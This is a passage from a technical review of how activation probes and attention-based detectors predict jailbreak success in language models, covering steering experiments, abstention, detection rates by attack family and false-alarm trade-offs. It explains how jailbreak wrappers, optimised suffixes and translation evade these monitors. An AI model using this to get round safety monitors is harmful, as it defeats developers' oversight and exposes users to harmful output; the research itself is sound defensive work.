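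Attacks that look alike can have different success rates. One version of prefix injection was the most successful method on Llama 3.2 3B, while another ranked in the lower half.

Kirch and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the poor transfer, that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the model. That may be correct, but a probe that had learned to recognise attack families would transfer just as badly even if all jailbreaks worked through one shared mechanism. A probe learns whatever separates successes from failures in its training data, and the family may be easier to detect than the mechanism. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features might exist and that their probes might have missed them. Luo and colleagues report that a readout trained on outcomes transferred better across wrappers.

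### Steering with the probes

Kirch and colleagues tested whether the features the probes use affect behaviour by changing the activations in each model's middle layer and measuring compliance with 100 plain harmful requests. For the linear probe, they added or subtracted a multiple of its weight vector, much as Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction.

The MLP and transformer probes have no single direction, so the researchers moved the activations in small steps, each in the direction that most changed the probe's prediction. They applied the changes to every token of the prompt and response, and kept only settings that barely changed performance on a general knowledge test.

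The unmodified models complied with 21.0% of the requests on average. Steering towards predicted success with the MLP probe raised this to 41.0%, while steering the other way reduced it to 4.8%. Steering with the linear probe had smaller effects, with averages of 27.8% and 15.2% respectively. Fine-tuning the models on the same data for one pass reduced compliance to 11.8%.

These results are evidence that the probes found something connected to compliance, but weaker evidence that non-linear features matter most. In a second experiment, which used probes trained on the middle layer alone, the linear probe had the larger effect in both directions, with averages of 33.4% and 13.2% compared with 22.0% and 16.2% for the MLP probe. This experiment did not require the models to keep their general knowledge scores, so its figures are not fully comparable with the first set. Neither experiment included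 a random change of equal size, which would show how much compliance shifts when the activations are merely disturbed.

As with the refusal direction, being able to steer the model's behavior is only weak evidence that a probe can predict how the model will respond to new attacks. The requests in this experiment also had no jailbreak wrappers.

### Letting the probe abstain

One remedy for a probe that is unreliable on some prompts is to let it abstain on them. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, built such a system with linear probes on the last input token. Most of their work concerns text classification, where the model writes an explanation before its answer and the probe is trained to predict that answer in advance. They also trained probes to predict whether the model would refuse a request.

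Their method of abstaining draws on conformal prediction, a family of techniques that control a classifier's error rate using a separate set of labelled examples, called a calibration set. After training the probe, they ran it on the calibration set and looked for the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 90% of the predictions above it were correct. In use, the probe predicts only if its confidence reaches the threshold. Otherwise the model generates its response as usual.

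An invented calibration set of 200 prompts shows how they choose the threshold:

| Confidence threshold | Prompts at or above it | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 78 | 97.5% |
| 0.80 | 120 | 110 | 91.7% |
| 0.70 | 150 | 132 | 88.0% |

Of these three thresholds, 0.80 is the lowest that meets the target. At that threshold, the probe would make a prediction for 120 of the 200 prompts and abstain on the other 80. Evaluating such a system requires both the share of prompts on which it makes a prediction and its accuracy on those prompts.

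To study refusals of harmful requests, Ashok and May instructed the model to refuse malicious requests and gave it malicious and benign prompts from WildJailbreak, which comes from the same 2024 work as Kirch and colleagues' requests. The probe was confident enough to make a prediction on 83% of the test prompts, and more than 90% of those predictions matched the model's behaviour. These refusals were much easier to predict than refusals of unanswerable questions, where the probe was confident on 44% of prompts in one dataset and 15% in another.

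The paper's conclusion presents this as a way to identify when a model will "fall victim to jailbreaking", but the benign prompts make the result hard to interpret. Suppose a test has 500 benign prompts, all of which the model answers, and 500 malicious ones, of which it answers 40. A detector that only recognises malicious requests would predict refusal for all 500 malicious prompts. Its predictions would match the model's behaviour on 960 of the 1,000 prompts but miss all 40 successful attacks. Ashok and May trained their probe on what the model did, so it may have learned more than to recognise malicious requests, but we can't tell from the overall agreement.

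The abstract of the later conference version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* describes the method as giving provable bounds on the probes' error. Such guarantees assume that the calibration and test data are exchangeable, which roughly means that they could have come from randomly splitting one dataset. A new attack family breaks this assumption, so the guarantee fails when an operator would most want it. Even on familiar data, the 90% figure is an average. If the probe makes 1,000 confident predictions and 950 are correct, the 50 errors could include every successful prompt from one rare attack. Not every test reached the target, either. When the probe predicted whether a response would follow a required format, its accuracy on one dataset fell to 84%.

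Abstention could still help with new attacks if the probe became less confident on unfamiliar prompts, but nothing makes a linear probe do this. Its confidence depends on how far an activation lies from the boundary between the two classes. The invented success probe from earlier had w = (−1, 1) and b = 2, and its example prompts had activations between 1 and 7 in each dimension. It gives a prompt at (1, 4) a score of sigmoid(5), or 0.993. A prompt at (−10, 4) is unlike any of the examples, yet the probe is more confident about it, with a score of sigmoid(16), which is almost exactly 1.

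One of Ashok and May's own experiments shows that a probe's confidence can be misleading. On a reading comprehension dataset, they trained probes on tokens at different points in the question. Probes on early tokens did little better than chance but were slightly more confident than probes on late tokens.

Ashok and May also tested their probes on new datasets, though only for multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification. For each test dataset, they trained and calibrated the probe on all the other datasets for the same task. Using the probe's prediction whenever it was confident reduced computation by 81% on average and the accuracy of the final answers by 2.3 percentage points. When the training and test data came from the same datasets, the average reduction in computation across all 27 of their classification datasets was 65%, with no average loss of accuracy. The two averages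 cover different tasks and are only roughly comparable, but they don't suggest that the probes abstained more often on unfamiliar data. The experiments did not include new kinds of jailbreak.

Ashok and May also found that fewer than 1,000 training examples were often enough. Probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did better than probes on the 3B and 8B versions, and accuracy was slightly lower for prompts that led to longer responses. The probes almost completely failed to predict whether an answer would be wrong, which Ashok and May attribute to the model lacking the necessary knowledge. Refusal should be easier to predict in this respect, since it depends on how the model processes the request rather than on facts it lacks.

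### Near-perfect accuracy on dataset labels

A newer study, *Refusal Before Decoding* (Collu, Conte and colleagues, 2026), reports much higher accuracy than Kirch and colleagues found. Collu, Conte and colleagues trained a separate probe on the last prompt token's activations at every layer of three models. The table shows the test accuracy of their linear probes at selected layers.

| Layer | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3Guard 4B | Qwen3.6 27B |
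|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.9% | 89.0% | 88.2% |
| 5 | 95.8% | 92.4% | 93.6% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 97.3% | 96.7% |
| 20 | 98.6% | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| 28 | 98.3% | 99.4% | 99.3% |

Linear probes were close to 90% accurate after the first layer and reached about 99% by the middle of each model. Small MLP probes gave similar results. Collu and colleagues conclude that a linear probe can detect refusal well before the final layer.

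The labels, however, are based on where each prompt came from or how it was written, not on whether these models refused it, so they are the same for all three models. The "refusable" prompts included 3,620 from five collections of harmful requests, and the "compliant" ones came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The researchers used other language models to help filter out borderline harmful prompts. They then had a language model write new prompts of both kinds, with harmful requests in the style of harmless ones and harmless requests in the style of harmful ones. The final dataset has 4,982 refusable prompts, so at least 1,362 of them must be rewrites, labeled refusable because the language model was told to write something illicit.

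These probes predict something close to the harmfulness of the request (H in the notation of Luo and colleagues) rather than the outcome (Y). Collu and colleagues acknowledge that one model may answer a prompt that another refuses, and suggest that this problem with the labels may contribute to the high accuracy in early layers. The result after a single layer also suggests this, because the model has done so little processing by then that the probe may be relying largely on the wording and topic of the request.

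The swapped styles made it harder for a probe to rely on differences in phrasing between the source datasets. The researchers also grouped similar prompts before splitting the data, so that near-copies would not appear in both the training and test sets. These precautions support the finding that activations distinguish harmful from harmless requests, but the labels still come from the datasets and don't record how the model responded.

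Both this study and that of Kirch and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B. Linear probes on the model identified the dataset label with up to 99.3% accuracy. Linear probes for jailbreak success were 83% accurate on known jailbreaks and 64% accurate on average on held-out ones. The prompts and probes differ between the studies, so these accuracies can be compared only roughly. But the 83% and 64% figures come from harmful requests alone, where recognising harm does not help predict whether a jailbreak will succeed.

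## Harm detectors tested on jailbreaks they were not trained on

Researchers must run many jailbreaks on the model before they can train a probe on outcomes. A harm detector needs only examples of harmful and harmless requests, so a developer can build one without knowing which attacks will come. It will work on a new attack if the model's activations still show that the request is harmful when unfamiliar jailbreak text surrounds it.

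Most studies of harm detectors measure how many attack prompts a detector catches, not how well it predicts whether the model will comply. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B resisted 88.3% of attacks with GCG suffixes without any added defence, and that the paper's detector flagged 85.4% of such attacks. Since 11.7% of the attacks succeeded and the detector missed 14.6%, it could have caught every successful attack or missed every one.

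In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) say that their detection rates measure attack prompts caught rather than harmful outputs prevented. They had tried to measure harm with automated judges, but when they checked 40 responses that the HarmBench judge had labeled harmful, only three met their stricter standard of actionable harm.

### Plain requests from unfamiliar datasets

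A harm detector can fail even without a jailbreak. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last token's activation in seven models. The harmless examples were ordinary instructions from Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from one of two collections of harmful questions. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on new prompts from the same datasets. But on two standard collections of harmful requests, the classifiers recognised at most 30.5% (HarmBench) and 43.4% (AdvBench). On some models they recognised almost none.

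To find out what the classifiers had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harm from harmful prompts while keeping their structure, such as by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". Classifiers trained on the original prompts correctly labeled only 8% to 37% of these versions as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%, so the classifiers had relied heavily on phrasing. This may also explain the failures on HarmBench and AdvBench, whose requests are mostly instructions and resemble the harmless Alpaca examples in form.

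Probes trained on other data can do much better. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested probes on three models. The probes caught 99.2% to 99.8% of AdvBench requests and 96.2% to 100% of HarmBench requests. They recognised plain requests from unfamiliar datasets, so their failures on jailbreaks probably come from the wrapper.

### Wrapped requests at the last token

Doda's probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, a safety system in which a probe reads the last prompt token and turns on a refusal component if it detects harm. He trained them only on plain harmful and benign prompts, then tested them on 900 prompts made by putting held-out SORRY-Bench requests into jailbreak templates from HarmBench. He also measured false alarms on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

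| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests caught | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Wrapped requests caught | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| False alarms on XSTest | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The probes missed between 118 and 328 of the 900 wrapped prompts. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but would also increase the number of false alarms, which was already high.

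Each probe compresses the activation to 64 numbers before classifying it, which might discard useful information. Increasing this to 1,024 numbers raised detection only from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama and from 86.9% to 87.6% on Mistral, and reduced it from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo3.

Doda argues that the wrapper moves the activation in directions that barely affect the probe's output. The probe compresses 4,096 numbers to 64, so it responds only to changes within a 64-dimensional subspace. Only 2.4% to 3.5% of the average difference between missed jailbreaks and benign training prompts (by squared length) lay in this subspace, compared with 9.0% to 12.6% of the difference between plain harmful and benign prompts. The share for a random direction would be about 64/4,096, or 1.6%. Part of this result is due to how the missed jailbreaks were chosen, since they are by definition the ones the probe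 classified as harmless.

Doda did not record the models' responses to these prompts. If Zhao and colleagues are right that the last token mainly reflects refusal, the missed jailbreaks might include many of the successful ones, but checking this would require the responses.

### Harm scores at earlier tokens

Doda then applied the same probes to every token of the missed jailbreaks. A text search found the original request in 87 of the 250 jailbreaks that the Llama probe missed, 65 of 118 for Mistral and 127 of 328 for OLMo3. In all of these prompts, the probe's score was above the threshold somewhere in the request and below it at the last token. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, and the score at the last token averaged 0.174. For 50 plain SORRY-Bench requests, the last-token score averaged 0.929.

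He concludes that evidence of harm is present earlier in the prompt but that the probe no longer detects it at the end. But the highest score within each harmless XSTest prompt also averaged 0.998 on Llama, so a high score in the middle of a prompt is weak evidence of harm. The probe was trained only on last tokens, and its scores on other tokens may not mean the same thing. A better test would put harmless requests into the same wrappers and compare their scores at the request with those of the harmful ones.

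Max-pooling, which takes the highest score over all tokens, does not fix the detector because it flagged 100% of the XSTest prompts as well as 100% of the jailbreaks. Every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. If each token of a harmless prompt had an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold, a 20-token prompt would trigger a false alarm 18% of the time and a 100-token prompt 63% of the time. Real token scores are not independent, but the risk still grows with length.

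Max-pooling can work better if developers train the probe with it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. One design, MultiMax, gives each token several scores, takes the highest value of each score over the prompt, and adds these values. A short harmful passage can then stand out in a long prompt, whereas averaging over all the tokens would dilute it. Another design first averages over windows of ten tokens, which reduces the effect of a single unusual token. The researchers kept existing jailbreaks out of the training data. Their work informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini, but they say it does not fully address jailbreaks.

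### Modelling the sequence of tokens

Doda's alternative uses the order of the activations as well as their values. He first reduced each token's activation to 64 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which activations vary most. He then fitted two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful prompts and one to benign prompts. A hidden Markov model assigns a probability to a whole sequence by treating the sequence as moving between a few unobserved states (two here), each of which tends to produce a different range of values.

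For a prompt with T tokens and compressed activations z, the score is:

s = [log p_harm(z) − log p_benign(z)] / T

Suppose a 20-token prompt has a log-probability of −900 under the harmful model and −930 under the benign one. Its score is 30/20 = 1.5, which favours the harmful model. Dividing by the token count T keeps prompts from getting extreme scores merely because they are long.

Doda chose the threshold using only the plain training prompts. The sequence model caught 98.1% of jailbreaks on Llama and 97.0% on both Mistral and OLMo3. These included 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the last-token probe had missed on Llama, 106 of 118 on Mistral and 310 of 328 on OLMo3. False alarms on XSTest fell to 9.5% on Llama, 15.0% on Mistral and 6.0% on OLMo3.

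The test does not show whether the sequence model detects the harmful request or the wrapper. All the jailbreaks had wrappers and none of the XSTest prompts did, so a detector that responds to long or unusual prompts could do well on both. Within the groups of prompts, the correlation between length and score ranged from −0.03 to 0.48, which suggests that length does not fully explain the scores. Doda lists length-controlled jailbreaks as future work and presents the model as a diagnostic tool rather than a finished detector.

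### Reading many layers and tokens together

Hu and colleagues looked for where in a prompt refusal develops. They ran pairs of prompts such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?", copied activations from the harmful run into the harmless one, and checked whether the model then refused. The effect was strongest in the middle layers just after the harmful word. It weakened over the following tokens and partly returned at the last one. On Llama 3.2 3B, the refusal rate peaked at more than 60% of pairs when they copied three layers at the token after the harmful word, compared with about 30% for the last token.

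Their detector, SALO (Sparse Activation Localization Operator), reads activations from about ten middle layers at every prompt token. Small trained filters slide across this grid of layers and tokens, each covering three neighbouring layers and two, three or five neighbouring tokens. SALO keeps each filter's strongest response and combines these into a score. It does not read words the model generates. The tests include prefilling attacks, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's answer, but the paper does not specify whether SALO reads those words.

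After the researchers removed prompts marked as jailbreaks, the training set had about 5,500 prompts. They set the threshold so that 10% of harmless XSTest prompts would trigger a false alarm, and used the same threshold for every attack. The table shows the detection rates on Llama 3.1 8B. The two projections use a difference-in-means direction.

| Detector | Plain harmful | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN |
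|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALO | 98.3% | 98.8% | 85.4% | 100% |
| Linear probe | 93.4% | 87.3% | 64.2% | 98.8% |
| Projection, last token | 13.3% | 16.9% | 0.4% | 18.0% |
| Projection, average over tokens | 31.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

SALO caught at least 88.3% of every type of attack on the other two models. The linear probe was less consistent, catching only 32.0% of AutoDAN prompts on Mistral. The last-token projection caught none of the GCG prompts on Qwen2.5 7B.

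Hu and colleagues argue that SALO succeeds on GCG because the suffix comes after the request, so it can't change the activations at the request itself. This argument doesn't apply to wrappers that put text before the request.

The averaged projection caught every jailbreak but fewer than a third of plain harmful requests. Its AUROC for separating harmful from harmless XSTest prompts was 0.49, about chance. The projection was probably responding to the wrapper or suffix, so perfect detection of unfamiliar attacks does not prove that a detector recognises harm. SALO's results on plain requests are much better evidence that it detects harm, but Hu and colleagues did not test it on harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers.

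Replacing the strongest response with an average cut SALO's detection of AutoDAN from 100% to zero. SALO also depends on the model recognising the harmful request, so it may miss encoded requests that the model fails to decode.

### Thresholds and real users' prompts

Hu and colleagues' false-alarm rate of 10% applies to XSTest, and the same threshold could give a different rate on real users' prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues studied this problem in four detectors that use a model's internal signals. These included a linear probe, HiddenDetect, which compares activations with a refusal direction, and GradSafe, which uses gradients and so requires computation beyond the normal pass over the prompt.

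*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces the fourth detector, MTK, which was developed without using any jailbreaks. MTK compares a prompt's last-token activation with those of 800 benign and 800 plain malicious reference prompts. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 by distance and averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign ones. The average is 5.5 when the ten nearest references are all benign and rises when malicious ones are among them. An anomaly detector trained on benign prompts then flags any prompt whose average rank follows an unusual pattern across the layers. Zhang and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 0.940 over ten attacks and four models.

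Tehabsim and colleagues set each detector's threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on Dolly, a set of curated instructions. At that threshold, MTK's false-alarm rate on ToxicChat, which contains real users' prompts, was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. Setting the threshold on other ToxicChat prompts instead lowered the rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but some attack families then went almost undetected.

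### Detection by attack family

The tests covered four models and 12 families of published jailbreaks. Neither this study nor Doda's includes the harder case of attackers who know the detector and optimise against it.

The table shows MTK's AUROC for five of the families, and its detection rate when the threshold is set for 5% false alarms on real users' prompts. SAA combines a prompt template with an optimised suffix, the Zulu attack translates the request into Zulu, and DrAttack splits the request into parts.

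| Family | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942, 11.4% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 2.6% |
| Zulu | 0.902, 3.4% | 0.975, 75.2% | 0.958, 68.8% | 0.866, 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969, 93.6% | 0.984, 95.6% | 0.925, 10.8% | 0.961, 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 0.922, 58.4% | 0.960, 86.2% | 0.928, 12.4% | 0.957, 78.8% |
| PAIR | 0.936, 76.8% | 0.956, 82.8% | 0.977, 90.6% | 0.939, 72.6% |

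On Llama 3, MTK caught one of the 500 SAA prompts (0.2%), despite an AUROC of 0.918. All 500 prompts contain the same request, so the researchers built another set with 850 different requests. MTK caught 0.7% of these with the suffixes and 96.9% without them, so the suffixes prevented it from detecting requests it would otherwise have caught.

An invented example shows how a high AUROC and near-zero detection can occur together. Suppose a detector scores 1,000 harmless prompts and 100 prompts from each of two attack families:

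| Score | Harmless prompts | Attack family A | Attack family B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 920 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0 to 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Every attack in family A scores above 920 of the 1,000 harmless prompts, so its AUROC is 0.92. In family B, 92 attacks score above all the harmless prompts and 8 score below them all, which also gives an AUROC of 0.92. A 5% false-positive limit allows 50 false alarms, so the threshold must be between 0.6 and 0.9. At that threshold, the detector catches 92% of family B and none of family A.

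Family A prompts score higher than most harmless prompts but lower than the few highest-scoring harmless ones. A slightly larger budget of 80 false alarms, or 8%, would let the operator lower the threshold to 0.5 and catch all of family A. Similarly, detection of SAA on Llama 2 rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

Some failures are worse because the detector ranks the attacks below harmless prompts. HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama 3 was 0.090, so no reasonable threshold would separate the attacks from the harmless prompts.

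### Changing the reference examples

MTK's results also depend on which reference prompts it uses. When the researchers drew new sets of reference prompts on Mistral and kept the test prompts fixed, detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100%. The random seeds in MTK's published settings gave unusually good results. Out of about 50 seeds for each model, the published one had the highest mean AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth.

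Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious references with prompts resembling SAA attacks, refitted the anomaly detector and reset the threshold. As a control, they replaced the same references with ordinary harmful prompts. The table shows detection of SAA first, then the mean for the other 11 families.

| Model | Original references | Ordinary replacements | SAA-like replacements |
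|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.0%, 61.0% | 0.0%, 55.5% | 70.6%, 56.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2%, 78.5% | 0.2%, 78.9% | 100%, 72.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.8%, 47.2% | 35.7%, 41.7% | 32.4%, 9.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 1.1%, 56.3% | 0.9%, 55.9% | 100%, 49.2% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the SAA-like examples raised detection of SAA to 100% but reduced mean detection of the other families by 6 to 7 percentage points. The control replacement had almost no effect on either figure, so the type of example caused the change. On Mistral, the SAA-like examples made detection worse for SAA and much worse for the other families. An operator who adds examples of a new attack therefore has to retest the detector on all the old attacks. SAA is also no longer an unfamiliar family once the reference set contains similar prompts.

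### A 1% false-alarm budget

Even a 5% false-alarm rate may be too high for a service with many harmless users. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best internal detector caught an average of 41.6% of attacks across the 12 families. This detector was the linear probe on Llama 3, trained on MTK's reference prompts. On the same model, MTK had a higher mean AUROC (0.962 compared with 0.938) but caught only 17.4% of attacks.

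Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks. A detector that catches 41.6% of attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch about 42 attacks and flag about 1,000 harmless prompts.

At the 1% budget, a perplexity filter, which does not use activations, caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, while the internal detectors caught almost none. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and optimised suffixes tend to be very improbable. The filter did poorly on fluent attacks, however, and its mean detection rate over all 12 families was at most 17.1%.

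Kramár and colleagues reduce errors by relying on their probe only when its score is very high or very low, and sending the other prompts to a larger classifier, a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash checking about 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. The combination still misses any attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless, because the language model never checks it.

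## A matched comparison of harm scores with real responses

Luo and colleagues compared harm scores with the model's subsequent responses to test whether a score that detects harmful requests also ranks successful attacks above failed ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the score ranked failed attacks above successful ones.

### The matched prompts

The researchers took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test collection. They used each request twice, once plain and once inside one of five wrappers, for a total of 400 prompts. The wrappers were a fictional role-play, a claim of special authority, a simulated assistant without filters, a compliant opening for the model to continue, and an academic pretext. They applied each wrapper to 20 harmful and 20 harmless requests.

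The design covers all four combinations of H (whether the request is harmful) and W (whether it has a wrapper), so a detector can't do well just by recognising wrappers. Every wrapped request also appears without its wrapper, which makes the effect of wrapping easy to isolate.

Llama answered the harmful prompts with up to 256 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, judged the responses. Luo and colleagues instructed a second judge, Qwen3 14B, to count only substantive, actionable help as success. They fixed the prompts, models and decoding settings before looking at the outcomes.

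### A score with a fixed reading position

The score comes from attention. Each layer of a model has several attention heads, and each head spreads a total weight of 1 over the current token and those before it. Luo and colleagues used the artificial tokens described earlier, which have a fixed place before the user's text, so that a wrapper would not move the point of measurement.

They inserted three of these tokens, each a trained vector that doesn't correspond to any word, and measured how much the final position attended to them in 20 selected heads. A classifier built from decision trees converted these measurements into a harm score. They trained the vectors and the classifier on safe and unsafe prompts from another collection, BeaverTails. They used the vectors only to compute the score, and the model produced its responses from the original prompts.

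The study's main result uses attention weights rather than residual-stream activations, so it applies to projections and activation probes only by analogy. One of the study's control scores, which uses refusal words, is closer to those methods.

### More harmful responses, weaker harm detection

| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain requests | Wrapped requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses to 100 harmful requests | 5 | 27 |
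| AUROC, harmful against harmless requests | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| AUROC, successful against failed attacks | | 0.220 |

Wrapping made the model more dangerous and the harm score less accurate, although harmful requests still usually scored above harmless ones (AUROC 0.803). The outcome AUROC, which compares only the wrapped harmful prompts with one another, was 0.220 (95% interval 0.109 to 0.343). The successful attack had the higher score in about 434 of the 1,971 pairs of one success and one failure, compared with about 986 expected from a random score.

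The two AUROCs for wrapped requests are compatible because most of the harmful prompts were failed attacks, which can raise the harm AUROC even when the detector does poorly on successful ones. As an invented example, suppose that a failed attack outscored a random harmless prompt 90% of the time and a successful one did so only 54% of the time. The harm AUROC would be (73 × 0.90 + 27 × 0.54)/100, or 0.80, even though the detector was barely better than chance on the successful attacks.

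### What a filter would block

The researchers also used the score as a filter. They chose thresholds on half of a set of harmless prompts, aiming for false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%, and measured the actual rates on the other half. The table shows the filter's results on the 100 wrapped harmful prompts.

| | No filter | 5% target | 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual false-alarm rate | 0% | 5.7% | 11.1% |
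| Failed attacks blocked, of 73 | 0 | 31 | 59 |
| Successful attacks blocked, of 27 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Attack prompts admitted | 100 | 65 | 33 |
| Harmful responses | 27 | 23 | 19 |
| Harmful responses per admitted attack | 27% | 35.4% | 57.6% |

At the 5% target, the filter blocks 35 attacks, but 31 of them would have failed anyway. Of the 65 it admits, 23 succeed, so the success rate among admitted attacks is 35.4%, up from 27% without the filter. The number of harmful responses still falls from 27 to 23. A filter that blocked prompts at random with the same 5.7% false-alarm rate would prevent only one or two of the 27 successes, compared with four for this filter.

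The rising percentage means that an attack that has passed the filter is more likely to succeed than one that has not yet been filtered. When the researchers added the 100 wrapped harmless prompts, the filter raised the share of admitted prompts that led to harm by only 0.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 when every prompt was harmful.

Reversed ranking, in which successful attacks score lower than failed ones, explains only some of the missed attacks. The researchers estimate that the filter would have missed 53% of them even without a wrapper, and that the general drop in scores after wrapping accounts for another 23%. Reversed ranking accounts for the remaining 24%, or about five attacks. This share rises to 53% at the 10% target. At the 1% target, the filter blocked nothing because the threshold was higher than every score in the test.

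### Why reversing the score does not work

Reversing the score raises the outcome AUROC from 0.220 to 0.780 among the 100 wrapped harmful prompts. But harmless prompts also have low scores, so a reversed score would rank wrapped harmless requests above wrapped harmful ones about 80% of the time. This would be a problem for most services, which receive mainly harmless prompts.

Imagine 1,000 prompts with these scores:

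| Prompts | Number | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 900 | 0.1 |
| Harmful, attack succeeds | 27 | 0.4 |
| Harmful, attack fails | 73 | 0.8 |

A filter that blocks scores above 0.6 stops only the 73 attacks that would have failed. The reversed filter, which blocks scores below 0.6, stops all 27 successful attacks but also all 900 harmless prompts. Blocking only scores between 0.2 and 0.6 would solve this artificial problem. But real scores overlap, and an operator would have to collect outcomes from the model to find a suitable range. The operator could instead use those outcomes to train a predictor directly.

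Reversing the score makes more sense for someone who already knows that every prompt is harmful, such as a researcher comparing attacks. But that researcher would first have to establish that the score ranks prompts backwards on the model in question, and on Mistral it was close to chance. Even on Llama, predicting success from only the average success rate of each of the five wrappers gives an AUROC of about 0.77, almost as good as the reversed score.

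### Differences between wrappers

Differences between the wrappers might explain the entire reversal, if the wrappers that worked best also reduced the score most. About 85% of the success-failure pairs combine prompts from different wrappers, so these differences could have a large effect.

Luo and colleagues checked whether differences between wrappers explain the reversal by subtracting each wrapper's average score from the scores of its prompts. The outcome AUROC rose to 0.333, with an interval from 0.236 to 0.444. Combining comparisons made within each wrapper gave 0.323, with an interval from 0.178 to 0.472. Differences between wrappers therefore explain only part of the reversal.

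Three of the wrappers produced only two successes each, too few to estimate an AUROC. In all five wrappers, the successful attacks had a lower average score than the failed ones, though in one the difference was only 0.03. The researchers also tested whether the relationship between score and success varied by wrapper, but in simulations, the test detected even a complete reversal in one wrapper only about 16% of the time. They therefore did not treat its result as evidence that the wrappers behave alike.

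### Longer prompts and diluted attention

A head's attention weights add up to 1, so a longer prompt can leave less attention for the three inserted vectors. This happened with the wrapped requests, where the share of attention on the system region (13 tokens before the user's text) was 0.225, down from 0.383 for plain requests.

Since the system region has the same length in every prompt, dividing by its share of attention corrects for the dilution. For a simple average over the 20 heads, without the trained classifier, this correction raised the outcome AUROC from 0.099 to 0.154. The classifier retrained on corrected measurements had an outcome AUROC of 0.351, up from 0.220 but still clearly below chance. Dilution may therefore contribute to the size of the reversal. Prompt length explained only about 4% of the variation in scores among plain or wrapped prompts.

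### Other judges and repeated responses

Qwen3 labeled 14 responses as successes, all of them among the 27 that Llama Guard had labeled as successes. The outcome AUROC was 0.220 with either judge, so the result does not depend on how the 13 disputed responses are labeled.

The result also doesn't depend on using a single response to each prompt. Luo and colleagues generated five more responses to each harmful prompt with random sampling and had Llama Guard judge them. The outcome AUROC ranged from 0.175 to 0.257 across the five sets. It was 0.252 when an attack counted as successful if any of its five responses was harmful.

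### Other internal signals

The inserted vectors might themselves have caused the reversal, since leaving them in place during generation changed whether the model refused for 7.5% of 200 prompts. To check this, the researchers built four other scores from Llama's internal signals and trained each to recognise harm on BeaverTails. They also included Llama Guard's verdict on the prompt, which comes from a separate model.

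| Signal | Harm AUROC, wrapped prompts | Outcome AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to learned vectors | 0.803 | 0.220 |
| Attention to inserted rare tokens | 0.760 | 0.195 |
| Attention at the same place, nothing inserted | 0.751 | 0.149 |
| Attention to the system prompt | 0.828 | 0.145 |
| Refusal logits at each layer | 0.782 | 0.248 |
| Llama Guard's verdict on the prompt | 0.840 | 0.507 |

All five internal scores show the reversal, including those that insert nothing. Llama Guard detects harmful requests about as well as the best internal score, but it ranks outcomes no better than chance.

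The refusal-logit score is the most relevant to activation probes. A logit is the number a model assigns to a possible next token before converting these numbers into probabilities. At each layer, the researchers compared the logits for words that begin refusals with those for words that begin compliant answers. They measured the logits at the last token of the template, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mainly reflect refusal.

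A low outcome AUROC is expected for a refusal signal, because a model that is about to refuse should give more weight to refusal words, and a refused attack is a failed attack. If used to predict attack failure instead, the same score would have an AUROC of 0.752. Refusal may also explain the other scores. Refusal and harm usually occur together in training data, so a classifier trained to recognise harm may partly pick up the model's tendency to refuse, which would give failed attacks higher scores than successful ones.

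Luo and colleagues offer a related hypothesis that wrapping weakens the features used to recognise harm and separately changes the processes that control compliance. Their experiments don't show which mechanism is responsible.

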